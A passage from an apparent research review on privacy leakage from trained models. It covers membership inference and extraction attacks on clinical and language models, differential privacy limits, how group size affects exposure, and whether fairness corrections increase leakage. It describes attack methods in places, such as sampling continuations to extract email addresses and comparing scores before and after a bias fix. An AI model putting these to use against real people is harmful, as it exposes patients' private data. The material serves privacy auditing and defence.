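The tests also group patients by one trait at a time. Medicaid patients may differ from others in age, illness or how often they visit, and any of these could make their records easier to recognize. Knolle and colleagues warn of the same problem with race in the mammogram data, where differences in breast density probably confound the comparison.

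Across all the comparisons combined, large excesses occurred mostly in groups that supplied less than 20% of a dataset's records, but the correlation between group size and excess was only weak to moderate. Being in a small group raises the risk of extreme exposure but does not determine it. This is consistent with Feldman's theory, in which memorization depends on how unusual a patient's record is.

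### What differential privacy did

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one record can change the trained model. Developers usually achieve it by capping each record's influence on each parameter update and adding random noise. A smaller epsilon (ε) means a stronger guarantee. The guarantee limits every possible membership attack, including ones not yet invented. Ignoring a very small term that most versions of the guarantee allow, no attack on a single record can have an AUC above e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 0.73 when ε is 1.

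Knolle and colleagues trained models on the electrocardiograms and the mammograms at several levels of protection. The risk to patients fell as the protection became stronger. But at ε = 1, some patients had AUCs above the limit the researchers had calculated for their training method.

This is consistent with the mathematics because the guarantee covered individual records, and some patients had several. In the worst case, two records from the same person double the effective epsilon, which raises the limit in the formula above from 0.73 to 0.88. Knolle and colleagues conclude that protecting everyone fully requires a guarantee for each patient, which limits the combined influence of all that patient's records. A guarantee for single records would least protect patients with frequent visits or repeated scans.

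### Extracting text from language models

Maricato (2026), in *Leak It*, traces the extraction of training text from language models to 2021, when Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered passages word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Later work extended the attack to commercial models and showed that memorization grows with model size and with the number of times a passage appears in the training data.

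Maricato measured how often models from Pythia, an open family whose training text is public, leak email addresses and phone numbers. For each of 500 documents containing an email address or phone number, Maricato gave a model the text just before the address or number and sampled 32 continuations. A document counted as leaked if at least one continuation contained the exact address or number, and none did when Maricato gave the model unrelated text instead. The largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, leaked 83 of the 500 (16.6%). The smallest, with 410 million, leaked 5.6%.

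The risk was uneven here too. At the largest size, 35.8% of documents leaked when the preceding text was code or similar, compared with 12.1% when it was ordinary prose. Maricato did not compare groups of people. On a separate benchmark, membership inference by sampling text from the models added nothing significant to a simple program that looked only at the documents. An audit that reported only average membership risk would have missed the leaks.

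Removing duplicate documents from the training data, a common precaution, made no detectable difference. The model trained on the deduplicated text leaked 14.0% of documents, compared with 12.8% for the model of the same size trained on the original text. One possible reason is that deduplication misses text that is similar but not identical. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) found that a modified copy can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact one, and that such copies are widespread in real data.

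Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, doubt that most leaks of this kind involve memorization. If a prompt contains a person's full name, a model may guess that the address is firstname.lastname@gmail.com without having seen it. Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual models on 32 languages and measured how much of each address or number already appeared in the prompt. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers correctly. On average, 90% of an email address overlapped with the prompt when the model recovered it, and 50% when it did not. When the researchers kept only prompts with little overlap, the success rate fell to nearly zero in every language. Models could also complete addresses that were not in their training data when the prompt contained enough clues.

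This weakens Maricato's result. Maricato's control uses unrelated text to rule out addresses that a model produces everywhere, such as a company's public contact address. But that text also leaves out the person's name, so the control can't separate addresses the model memorized from ones it worked out from the name, and some of the 83 leaks may be guesses. Phone numbers are harder to guess than addresses, though, and the largest model still leaked 9.5% of them. Luo and colleagues also took only each model's most likely answer, whereas Maricato allowed 32 tries, so Luo's lower rates partly reflect a weaker attack.

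A model's correct guess about a person can harm them as much as a memorized address, but leaving that person's data out of training would prevent only the memorization.

Luo and colleagues compared languages, which is the closest any of these text studies comes to comparing groups of people. They found no systematic relation between how much text a language has in the training data and how much the models leaked. French had the most phone numbers recovered, mainly because many of them differed from a number in the prompt by only one or two digits.

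### Membership inference against language models

The likelihood-ratio attack takes a lot of compute to run on language models because the attacker has to train many of them. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models on web text. The models had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, far fewer than current commercial models but many more than those in earlier tests of this attack.

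Models trained as developers usually train them, with one pass through an amount of text suited to the model's size, had AUCs below 0.7, and larger models were not consistently more exposed. The AUC was 0.699 for the model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the one with 1 billion. Larger models leaked more when the amount of text was fixed at about 8.3 million examples. This agrees with the skin-image experiment, which also used a fixed dataset.

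Training on the same text repeatedly raised the AUC. For a model with 44 million parameters, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass through all the text and 0.744 after two passes through half of it. For a model with 140 million parameters, it rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Developers who adapt a language model to a small set of medical records often go through them several times, so their models may leak more than these averages suggest.

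Hayes and colleagues also found that long examples and those the model saw late in training were easier to detect. Of the 1,000 examples that the attack most strongly identified as members, 713 were in the training data. But the easiest of those 713 to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of the model reproducing it. The researchers found no correlation between how easily an example could be detected and how easily it could be extracted.

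Knolle and colleagues suggest that their findings on diagnostic models have far-reaching implications for generative models, because membership inference can help an attacker extract training data. But in Hayes and colleagues' experiments, an example that was easy to detect was still almost impossible to extract. If medical models behave the same way, a group whose members are easy to detect would not necessarily have its records reproduced more often.

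### Models trained on health records

Health records are more sensitive than web text, and the newest studies differ widely on how much of them a model exposes.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) report the highest figures in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*. They further trained general and medical language models on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System to diagnose diseases. The models became more accurate but also reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information, a US legal category that includes names and other identifiers. In a manual check of 200 outputs, Li and colleagues counted 98 cases of other potentially sensitive details, such as family relationships and treatments.

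Not everything a medical model memorizes is private. Li and colleagues also read 400 memorized passages that one model reproduced from a collection of clinical guidelines, and 192 were standard disclaimers. A high rate of copied text can therefore be a poor measure of the risk to patients.

Two other teams used MIMIC-IV, a public dataset of de-identified records from a Boston hospital, and found much less exposure. Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, attacked a model that answers questions about patients' histories. They tested 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data and 10,000 others. The attack's AUC was 0.539. At a false positive rate of 1%, it correctly identified 146 of the 10,000 training pairs (1.46%) and wrongly flagged 100 of the others. The team used no reference models and pooled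 all the pairs, so their attack was weaker than the one in Knolle and colleagues' audit, and a few highly exposed patients would not have shown up.

A model that correctly continues a patient's record may have memorized that patient, or it may have learned how diseases usually progress. To distinguish the two, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, added a random letter, A or B, to the end of every patient's record and tested whether the model could later identify each patient's letter. Nothing in medicine predicts the letter, so the model could do better than chance only by memorizing it.

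The researchers trained the model on 228,508 patients. Given a patient's history, it picked the right letter with an AUC of 0.549 for patients in the training data and 0.500 for others. To check that the test could detect strong memorization, they overtrained another model on only 1,000 patients, and its AUC was 1.000. They also tried to get a model to reveal depression by giving it the shortest opening of a record that belonged to only one training patient, without the diagnosis. The model produced the diagnosis in 16.4% of continuations for training patients and 16.8% for patients outside the training data.

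Differences in the data and the training could explain much of the gap between these studies and the Yale one. The Yale study used only 10,000 records, and they contained identifiers. The MIMIC-IV records had already had names removed, and Stibbe and colleagues converted them into lists of codes for diagnoses, drugs and tests, so their model had no names to reproduce. Stibbe and colleagues also note that average results like theirs reveal little about the few most exposed patients.

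Only Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tested particular groups of patients in a generative model. They trained a model to predict the next entries in a patient's record, again on MIMIC-IV, and checked whether it would reveal infectious diseases, substance abuse or mental illness. The model did little better than guessing when given only basic facts such as a patient's age, but reached an AUC between 0.72 and 0.75 when given the first 50 codes of a record. Much of that performance could come from ordinary medical inference, such as predicting HIV from a low count of certain immune cells, rather than memorization.

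To look for memorization in small groups, Tonekaboni and colleagues picked patients with a diagnosis or procedure that appeared only once in the training data, and gave the model each patient's age and that rare code. The model gave a high probability to a sensitive condition in two cases, but the rare codes were dependence on sedatives and a mild manic episode, which are already forms of substance abuse and mental illness. They also ran their tests separately on patients over 85, about 5% of the dataset, arguing that a leak would do more harm to people who are easier to identify. They didn't compare groups by race, sex or insurance, the traits for which Knolle and colleagues found differences in diagnostic models.

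### Exposure and the accuracy gap

Knolle and colleagues' results don't establish that a model has to expose small groups more in order to serve them well. Nobody in these studies closed a model's performance gap for one group and then measured the exposure again. Knolle and colleagues trained all their models in the ordinary way, so the excess exposure they found was there before any attempt to help the group. They also reported diagnostic accuracy only for each dataset as a whole, so their results don't show whether Medicaid patients, for example, received better or worse predictions from the models that exposed them most.

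Their method could answer the question directly. A team could train 200 models in the usual way on random halves of the patients, train 200 more on the same halves with a remedy for the gap, and compare each patient's two AUCs. If the remedy raised the AUCs of patients in the group it was meant to help, closing the gap would have reduced their privacy.

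## Does training on more people from a group make each of them more exposed or less?

The most obvious way to close a gap is to collect more records from the group the model serves badly. If the hypothetical hospital raises the number of group B patients in its training data from 200 to 2,000, each of the original 200 should become harder to detect, because the classifier now learns about group B from ten times as many people. But the hospital also puts 1,800 more patients at some risk, and an attacker can expect to identify more people in total.

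### One record's effect on the model

Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, explain why small groups are more exposed by using influence functions, a standard statistical tool for estimating how much a model would change if one record were missing. Ignoring the sign, leaving out patient i changes the classifier's parameters by about

(1/n) H⁻¹ gᵢ

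Here n is the number of training records, gᵢ is the pull of patient i's record on the parameters, and H measures how steeply the average error rises as the parameters move away from their best values. If it rises steeply, the other records keep any one record from moving the parameters far.

The attacker cares about how much this changes the classifier's score for the patient's own X-ray, which is

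Δᵢ ≈ (1/n) ∇s(xᵢ)ᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

where ∇s(xᵢ) describes how strongly the score responds to each parameter. H is an average over all the records, so it splits into one part for each group:

H = (n_A/n) H_A + (n_B/n) H_B

Now suppose that only group B's records hold in place the parameters that matter for group B. Then H⁻¹ is approximately (n/n_B) H_B⁻¹ for those parameters, the total n cancels, and

Δᵢ ≈ (1/n_B) ∇s(xᵢ)ᵀ H_B⁻¹ gᵢ

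One record's effect is therefore inversely proportional to the size of its group, regardless of the other group's size. Increasing the group from 200 to 2,000 patients cuts the effect to a tenth.

Suleymanov and colleagues list three conditions, any one of which justifies separating the groups in this way: the groups' records look different, different parameters specialize in different groups, or the boundary between ill and healthy depends mainly on group B's own records, wherever those records lie. The derivation assumes a yes-or-no label and a smooth model such as logistic regression, and it keeps only the first-order terms. It explains the pattern but does not give precise predictions for a neural network, though the smallest groups were also the most exposed in the team's tests on tabular data.

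The conditions may fail for diseases that look the same in both groups. Group A's records then help determine the same parameters, so a group B patient's influence is closer to 1 in 10,000 than to 1 in 200. Adding 1,800 patients would hardly change her exposure, which would already be low.

### Why exposure falls more slowly than influence

An attacker can't observe a record's influence directly, because the classifier also depends on which other patients are in the training data. For example, a model might consist of a single number, the average of one blood measurement among the group B patients in its training data. The measurement has a standard deviation of 10, and one patient is 30 above the average.

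With 200 patients, replacing a typical patient with her raises the average by 0.15. The average of 200 randomly chosen patients has a standard deviation of about 0.71, so a rise of 0.15 is hard to notice. With 2,000 patients, she raises the average by only 0.015, and the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.22. The attacker's success depends on the ratio of her effect to this random variation. Her effect shrinks tenfold and the variation about 3.2-fold, so the ratio falls about 3.2-fold, from 0.21 to 0.067.

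Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, prove the same relationship for a simple classifier. It stores the average of S training examples for each class (each possible answer, such as "ill" or "healthy") and compares every new example with those averages. A record shifts its own score by an amount proportional to 1/S, and the random variation in that score is proportional to 1/√S. Writing TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, the best possible attack achieves

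TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + r), with r = c/√S

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and c is larger for more unusual records. When r is small, the attacker's advantage, TPR − FPR, is proportional to r. So the advantage falls with the square root of the number of examples, even though each record's influence falls in direct proportion to that number.

This protection depends on the attacker not knowing who else is in the data. An attacker who knew the other 199 blood measurements could subtract them from the total and recover the last one exactly, and the same would work if the attacker knew the other 1,999. Tobaben and colleagues warn that their law may not hold against an attacker who has other records from the training set.

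### Measurements on trained classifiers

To test the law, Tobaben and colleagues took an image network already trained on a large public collection and trained only its last layer on new data, using six datasets with 2 to 100 classes and 8 to 65,536 examples per class. They ran the likelihood-ratio attack with 256 reference models. The table shows their results for Patch Camelyon, a dataset of tissue images that the classifier sorts by whether they contain tumor cells.

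| Examples per class | TPR at an FPR of 10% | TPR at an FPR of 1% | TPR at an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 26.6% | 8.6% | 3.2% |
| 2,048 | 16.4% | 3.7% | 0.9% |
| 16,384 | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| 65,536 | 10.5% | 1.2% | 0.2% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, the advantage was 7.6 percentage points with 256 examples per class and 2.7 points with 2,048. It fell 2.8-fold for eight times as many examples, as a square-root law implies. Across all six datasets, the advantage was proportional to the number of examples per class raised to the power −0.51 at a false positive rate of 10%, −0.56 at 1% and −0.63 at 0.1%. The fitted equation, which also included the number of classes, explained at least 93% of the variation and predicted the results for a different network reasonably well.

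Collecting more data made the average person in the dataset less exposed and raised the classifier's accuracy on new tissue images from 82.8% with the fewest examples to 85.6% with the most.

### The most exposed patients

Averages can hide a few people at high risk, as they did in the audit by Knolle and colleagues. Azize and Basu (2024), in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*, calculated the risk to each individual when a model publishes only the average of its training records. They give each person a leakage score,

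m = (1/n) Σⱼ (zⱼ − μⱼ)² / σⱼ²

where zⱼ is the person's value for feature j, and μⱼ and σⱼ are that feature's mean and standard deviation in the population. The score is the person's squared distance from the average, divided by the number of people in the data. At the best cutoff, the attacker's advantage is approximately Φ(√m/2) − Φ(−√m/2).

Suppose the hospital publishes the averages of 100 independent measurements for its group B patients. For a patient who is one standard deviation from the mean on each measurement, the formula gives an advantage of 28% with 200 patients and 9% with 2,000. For a patient three standard deviations away on each, it gives 71% and 26%. The formula squares the distance, so the group must be nine times as large to hide the unusual patient as well as the typical one. Going from 200 to 2,000 patients also reduces the advantage against her by a smaller factor,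 because an advantage can't exceed 100% and hers starts closer to that limit.

Tobaben and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they measured the risk to each tissue image separately, at a false positive rate of 10%. The risk at the 95th, 99th and 99.9th percentiles fell roughly in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of examples, which is an exponent of −0.5. For the most exposed image, the exponent was only −0.27. The attack's true positive rate on that image was 77% with 16,384 examples per class and still 49% with 65,536.

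An exponent of −0.27 means that ten times as many examples reduce the greatest individual advantage by a factor of only about 1.9. The reduction would probably be even smaller at the invented hospital, because the fitted line gives an impossible advantage of more than 100% when extended down to 2,000 examples. More likely, the attack would recognize the most exposed group B patient nearly every time, whether the hospital had 200 group B patients or 2,000.

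Feldman's long-tail theory suggests a reason. If only one patient in group B has a particular condition, adding patients with other conditions still leaves her as the group's only example of it.

### Individual risk and total risk

If group B behaves like a class in these experiments, the fitted equation predicts that an attacker's advantage against the average group B patient, at a false positive rate of 10%, falls 3.2-fold, from 15.0 percentage points with 200 patients to 4.7 points with 2,000.

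Tobaben and colleagues don't calculate the total number of people at risk, but the same equation gives it. Multiplying the advantage by the number of patients gives the number of members the attack is expected to identify beyond those it would flag by chance. That number is 30 with 200 patients and 94 with 2,000. Under an exact square-root law, a tenfold increase in patients lowers the attack's advantage against each person and raises the total by the same factor, about 3.2.

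When the hospital adds new patients' records, the risk falls for the original patients, but the new patients become exposed. Among the original 200 patients, the expected number identified beyond chance drops from 30 to 9. Among the new patients, who previously faced no risk from this classifier, the expected number is about 85.

A false positive rate of 10% is lenient, so many of the attacker's flags would be wrong. At 0.1%, the attacker's advantage per person falls 4.2-fold and the total rises only 2.4-fold, from 6 patients to 14. The total would stop growing only if the advantage per person fell at least as fast as the number of examples grew, and none of the fitted exponents is close to that rate.

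Whether a larger group is better for privacy therefore depends on whose privacy is considered. A patient already in the data should usually want more people from the group to be added. A regulator who wants to limit how many people a model exposes has a reason to object, especially if the extra records do little for accuracy.

### How many examples would be enough

Differential privacy provides a yardstick for how much protection a large group gives. At a given ε, it limits the true positive rate of any attack to at most

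TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

where δ is a very small allowance, here 0.00001. (A second limit matters only at higher false positive rates.) When ε is 1, an attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% can catch at most 0.27% of members. Tobaben and colleagues used their fitted equation to estimate how many examples per class an ordinary model with two classes would need before the attack did no better than that.

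Meeting the limit on average would take about 19,000 examples per class, nearly twice as many patients as the invented hospital has in its whole training set. At a false positive rate of 10%, where the limit is a looser 27%, 160 examples would be enough on average, but protecting the most exposed person would take about 7 million. The last figure is very uncertain because it is more than 100 times the size of the largest class tested.

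Reaching these numbers would not give patients the same protection as differential privacy with an ε of 1, because the estimates cover only one attack on particular datasets. Tobaben and colleagues also point out that models trained with differential privacy tend to be much less vulnerable than their formal limit allows.

The estimates may also be too high. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) show in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* that the usual way of testing these attacks exaggerates exposure. Researchers normally train all their reference models on random halves of one pool of records, so any two models share many records and differ less than models trained on fresh samples would. This can roughly halve the variance of the scores, which inflates the ratio r by a factor of about 1.4. A patient with a true AUC of 0.70 would then appear to have one of 0.77.

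Correcting for this would nearly halve the 19,000. The correction should hardly affect the exponents, because Tobaben and colleagues used half of the pool at every size. Knolle and colleagues also trained the models in their audit on random halves, so some of their highest individual AUCs are probably overstated for the same reason.

### Where the law may not apply

The experiments counted examples per class, not per demographic group. Tobaben and colleagues' classifiers had to tell the classes apart, so each class had its own parameters. The hospital's classifier only separates ill from healthy patients, and it may use mostly the same parameters for groups A and B. Applying the law to group B assumes, as the influence-function derivation does, that the model learns about the group largely from the group's own records.

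The attack also caught more members when the model had more classes. In tests on everyday photographs with 32 images per class, it caught 3.5% of members with two classes and 21.1% with 64, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A model that chooses among dozens of diagnoses could therefore expose the patients in its training data more than one that answers yes or no, even with the same number of examples per diagnosis.

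Models trained from scratch leaked more than the power law implies. In earlier results that Tobaben and colleagues used for comparison, the attack caught about 11% of members at a 1% false positive rate when a network was trained from scratch on 2,500 images per class. On the same dataset, it caught 3.9% when only the last layer was trained, with 2,048 images per class. Some of the difference may come from a stronger version of the attack in the earlier work. But a network trained from scratch also has to learn all its parameters from the sensitive data, and Tobaben and colleagues caution that the power law might not hold for large networks trained this way.

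New records may also come from people unlike those already in the group. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) found that the training images an attack recognized most easily lay mainly at the edges of their class in the network's internal representation. The network tended to classify these images using parts of the picture unrelated to the class. If the 1,800 new patients come from another hospital with different scanners, they may form a separate cluster. The original 200 would then gain little protection, and any new patients who resemble neither cluster would be among the easiest to detect.

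Membership inference may also reveal nothing new about members of very small groups, because it is informative only if outsiders are unsure who is in the data. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) points out that when a dataset covers an entire population, everyone in that population is known to be a member. If the hospital recruited every patient in its region with a rare disease, anyone who knew that a person in the region had the disease would also know, without querying the model, that the person's record was in the training data.

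## Do fairness corrections make a model leak more about the group they are meant to help?

If the invented hospital can't recruit more patients from group B, it can still try to narrow the gap by changing how it trains the classifier on the same 10,000 records or how it uses the classifier's scores. These changes, called fairness corrections, usually require group labels, as *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out, so the hospital may have to hold more sensitive data even though it adds nobody to the dataset. Their effect on leakage varies. Corrections that make the classifier fit group B's training records more closely tend to make those patients easier to detect, while those that make it less confident tend to make them harder to detect.

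### How the corrections work

Reweighting makes errors on some records count more during training. If the hospital gives each group B patient a weight of 49, the 200 patients in group B together count as much as the 9,800 in group A. Each group B record then pulls on the parameters 49 times as hard, which could make that patient easier to detect. But Suleymanov and colleagues show that the weights have a second effect. Leaving out patient i now changes the parameters by about

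(wᵢ/n) H_w⁻¹ gᵢ

where wᵢ is the patient's weight and H_w is the earlier H with the weights applied. Suppose only group B's records determine a certain parameter. The weights multiply the patient's pull by 49, but they also multiply the resistance from the other group B records by 49. The two effects cancel, and the patient's share of the influence stays at 1 in 200. If both groups determine the parameter, the patient's share rises from 1 in 10,000 to 49 in 19,600, or 1 in 400. Reweighting should therefore mainly expose group B patients whose cases resemble group A's, and who were well hidden before. It can also reduce exposure, because a classifier that fits group B better makes smaller errors on those patients, and the pull gᵢ shrinks with the errors.

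The hospital could instead impose a constraint during training that requires equal error rates. A widely used rule, equalized odds, treats ill and healthy patients separately. The training program looks for the most accurate classifier that satisfies

|Pr(wrong | group A, diagnosis y) − Pr(wrong | group B, diagnosis y)| ≤ δ

for both diagnoses y, where δ is the largest difference the developer allows. Suppose 40 of the 200 group B patients in the training data are ill, and the classifier recognizes 24 of them (60%), compared with 90% of the ill patients in group A. To match group A, it has to recognize 36. It could do this by learning a sign of the disease that is common in group B, or by memorizing 12 more patients. Either way satisfies the constraint, because the program checks error rates only on the training data. The program could also satisfy it by making the classifier worse for group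 A, which requires no new memorization.

Adjusting the outputs after training doesn't change the parameters, so the classifier has memorized exactly as much as before. The hospital might lower the threshold for calling a group B patient ill, or replace some patients' scores with the average for their group. An outsider who sees only the adjusted outputs may learn less, since a group average reveals almost nothing about one patient.

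### Memorizing a small group to satisfy a constraint

The debate began with *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness* (Chang and Shokri, 2020), which reported that fairness constraints increase leakage most for the people they are meant to help. Chang and Shokri generated 2,500 artificial records, each with two numerical features, a group and a yes-or-no label, and trained small neural networks on half of them. A fifth of the records came from a minority group, and only a tenth of those had the label "no", so the training data contained about 25 minority records with that label.

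Their attack classifies a record as a member if the model's error on it is below a cutoff, with a separate cutoff for each combination of group and label. They scored it by averaging the share of members and the share of non-members that it classifies correctly, so guessing scores 50%. The table shows the results for the minority group's "no" records.

| Model | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Attack accuracy |
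|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 52.2% | 39.1% | 63.9% |
| Constraint during training | 80.1% | 49.2% | 68.8% |
| Outputs adjusted after training | 48.4% | 41.0% | 55.0% |

The constraint made the networks 28 points more accurate on the subgroup's training records but only 10 points more accurate on new ones. Chang and Shokri also measured memorization, the difference between a model's error on a record when it has trained on that record and when it hasn't. For this subgroup, memorization was 0.58 with the constraint, about twice the level without it. The constraint also raised the attack's accuracy on one record from 63% to 93%. They concluded that when a model can't find a general pattern for a small group, a constraint leads it to memorize the group's members.

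Adjusting the outputs reduced leakage, but it equalized the groups by cutting accuracy on the majority group's new "no" records from 84.7% to 47.9%.

Leakage also depended on which errors the constraint equalized. In a separate set of runs, equalizing errors only among "yes" records left the attack's accuracy on the minority's "no" records almost unchanged, at 60.5% compared with 60.7%. Equalizing errors among "no" records raised it to 67.9%.

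Chang and Shokri then trained decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions, on real data about law students, bank customers and criminal defendants. In all five tests, the fairness constraint made the worst-served subgroup easier to detect, by 2 to 11 points. The largest increase was for white law students with the unfavorable outcome, who made up 2.7% of their dataset. The attack's accuracy on them rose from 71.1% to 81.8%, while the model's accuracy on new students like them rose only from 10.8% to 11.8%. The gap between them and non-white students with the same outcome narrowed, mainly because accuracy for the non-white students fell from 28.6% to 23.3%.

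These attack figures are somewhat too high, because Chang and Shokri chose whichever cutoff best separated members from non-members. A real attacker couldn't do that without knowing which records were members, and the method exaggerates leakage most for tiny groups. With 25 members and 25 non-members, choosing the best cutoff for each model would give an average accuracy of about 58% even if the models leaked nothing. But this bias affects corrected and uncorrected models alike, so it can't easily explain the difference between them.

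### Corrected models that resisted the usual attacks

In *When Fairness Meets Privacy* (2023), Tian, Zhang and colleagues questioned whether a result obtained mostly from decision trees and one type of attack would hold for neural networks. They attacked networks trained for yes-or-no tasks and found that fairness corrections made them leak less. In *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* (2025), Tian, Zhang and colleagues extended the work to more than 400 models trained on photographs of faces.

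In the main test, the network had to tell whether a celebrity was smiling, and nine in ten training photographs showed people of the same sex. A correction that blends training examples together reduced the gap in error rates between the sexes from 21.7 to 5.6 points and raised overall accuracy from 87.6% to 90.5%. The table shows how well two attacks worked on the training photographs. The first uses the network's scores directly, and the second is the likelihood-ratio attack.

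| Scores available to the attacker | Accuracy of the score-based attack | True positive rate of the likelihood-ratio attack, at a false positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected network only | 59.8% | 0.6% |
| Corrected network only | 53.2% | 0.2% |
| Both networks | 60.6% | 1.2% |

The correction made the network less confident about most of its training photographs, so members and non-members received more similar scores. A yes-or-no network also gives an attacker little information, because its two probabilities always add up to 100% and each answer therefore contains only one number. The attack programs ended up simply applying a cutoff to that number.

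The attack in the last row uses the difference between the two networks' scores. The correction lowered the scores of most majority-group photographs in the training data and raised those of the minority, but it changed the scores of photographs outside the training data much less. A large shift therefore suggests that a photograph was in the training data. An attacker could collect both sets of scores by querying an online service before and after its developer fixes a bias, and could even prompt the fix by reporting the bias.

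Having both networks helped the attacker only slightly. In seven combinations of dataset, task and trait, the score-based attack was 0.3 to 2.7 points more accurate with both networks than with the uncorrected one alone, so the attacker could have learned most of the same information from the uncorrected network. If the hospital releases only its corrected classifier, an outsider can't compare the two.

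Having both networks helped an attacker much more with inferring a trait. From the smile scores, the attacker guessed the sex of the person in a photograph with 56.5% accuracy using the uncorrected network, 47.5% using the corrected one and 75.2% using both. This puts anyone whose photograph goes through both versions at risk, whether or not they were in the training data.

Tian and colleagues pooled all the training photographs, nine in ten of which came from the majority. A drop in confidence for the majority could therefore lower the average even if the minority became easier to detect. Their plots show the minority's scores rising after the correction, so their result doesn't contradict Chang and Shokri's finding about small groups.

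### Why low false positive rates change the picture

Averages can also mislead within a group. Suppose two attackers each test the hospital's 10,000 training patients and 10,000 outsiders. The first flags 5,300 patients and 4,700 outsiders. The second flags only 610 patients and 10 outsiders. Both attacks have an accuracy of 53%, but only 53% of the first attacker's flags are correct, barely better than chance, compared with 98% of the second's. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) cites an argument by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that average accuracy and AUC often don't correlate with success at low false positive rates, which is why researchers now usually report the true positive rate at those rates.

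Purkait, Brighton and Keuleers (2025), in *Exposing Hidden Vulnerabilities*, applied this standard to three fairness corrections on data about law students, bank customers and criminal defendants, the same subjects Chang and Shokri had studied. They found that the usual attacks underestimate leakage, especially for sensitive subgroups. Their own attack compares the model's output for a person with its outputs for non-members of the same subgroup. It identified more members than the usual attacks at every false positive rate, including very low ones, without more data or computing power.

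Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025), in *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, measured leakage for each group separately, mostly at a false positive rate of 0.1%. They compared ordinary training with two corrections. Group-robust training minimizes the error of the worst-performing group, and last-layer retraining adjusts only the network's final layer. They used the same random subsets of the data for each method, so the comparison comes close to the before-and-after test that Knolle and colleagues did not run in their audit of clinical models.

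Both corrections raised accuracy for the worst-served groups but hardly changed their exposure. In the most exposed group of celebrity photographs, the likelihood-ratio attack identified 4.61% of members after ordinary training, 4.56% after group-robust training and 4.77% after last-layer retraining. These differences are well within the margin of error. In a less exposed group, the rate was about 0.3% with all three methods.

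Zhang and colleagues attribute this to memorization. The corrected networks had learned nearly the same internal features as the uncorrected ones, and memorization of the most exposed groups did not fall. On bird photographs, group-robust training increased it. But all the reference models used standard training, so they resembled the uncorrected networks more closely than the corrected ones, and the attack may have understated leakage from the corrected networks.

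### An audit of five corrections

In July 2026, Suleymanov and colleagues published a broader comparison. They used ten versions of six public datasets, with 1,000 to 30,448 records each, covering bank marketing, criminal defendants, law school admissions, law school grades, credit and medical care. They also used an artificial dataset based on Chang and Shokri's design. They divided each dataset into four subgroups, by a trait (race, sex or age) and by whether the person's true outcome was favorable.

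The audit covered decision trees, random forests (which combine the answers of 100 trees) and neural networks, and averaged results over 20 runs. It used three attacks. The first was a version of the likelihood-ratio attack that fits its two curves to a whole subgroup instead of to one record. The second used the cutoff on the model's error that best separated members from non-members, and the third chose the best cutoff from a list based on a separate sample of the population. Because the audit scored whole subgroups, it measured the average risk in each and could not reveal a few highly exposed individuals.

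| Correction | What it changes | Effect on leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic records | Adds artificial records or removes real ones to balance outcomes between groups | Modest reductions on some datasets |
| Disparate impact remover | Alters the recorded features so that they reveal less about the group | Sometimes higher, sometimes lower |
| Reweighting | Changes how much each record counts | Small but fairly stable reductions |
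| Equal-error constraint | Changes the training objective | Largest reductions for random forests, poor results for single trees and networks |
| Output adjustment | Changes the scores after training | Attack accuracy near 50%, with unpredictable effects on accuracy |

Synthetic records should hide real patients by making their group larger, but only if the new records add independent information. Near-copies of real patients' records would do little to hide them.

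Suleymanov and colleagues report that the corrections changed overall accuracy by no more than 1 to 3 points, while accuracy for individual subgroups moved by up to 33 points. Some shifts in their tables are larger. On the artificial data, adjusting a decision tree's outputs cut accuracy for the majority group's unfavorable cases from 88% to 5%. Given the subgroup sizes in that dataset, overall accuracy must have fallen from about 87% to 57%, so the 1-to-3-point figure can't apply to that case.

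A correction can also hurt a small subgroup. In the bank data, reweighting lowered a decision tree's accuracy for customers under 25 with the favorable outcome from 50% to 34%. The usual formula for the weights probably explains why:

weight = (share of people in the group × share of people with the outcome) / share of people with both

In Chang and Shokri's version of the bank data, 2.9% of customers were under 25, 12.7% had the favorable outcome and 0.7% were in both categories. The formula gives customers in both categories a weight of about 0.5, half that of an ordinary record. It reduces their weight, even though they are few, because it removes the association between age and outcome, and young customers had the favorable outcome more often than older ones.

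On the medical data, the corrections changed little. A decision tree correctly classified 34% of non-white people with the favorable outcome, and the best of the first four corrections raised this to 38%.

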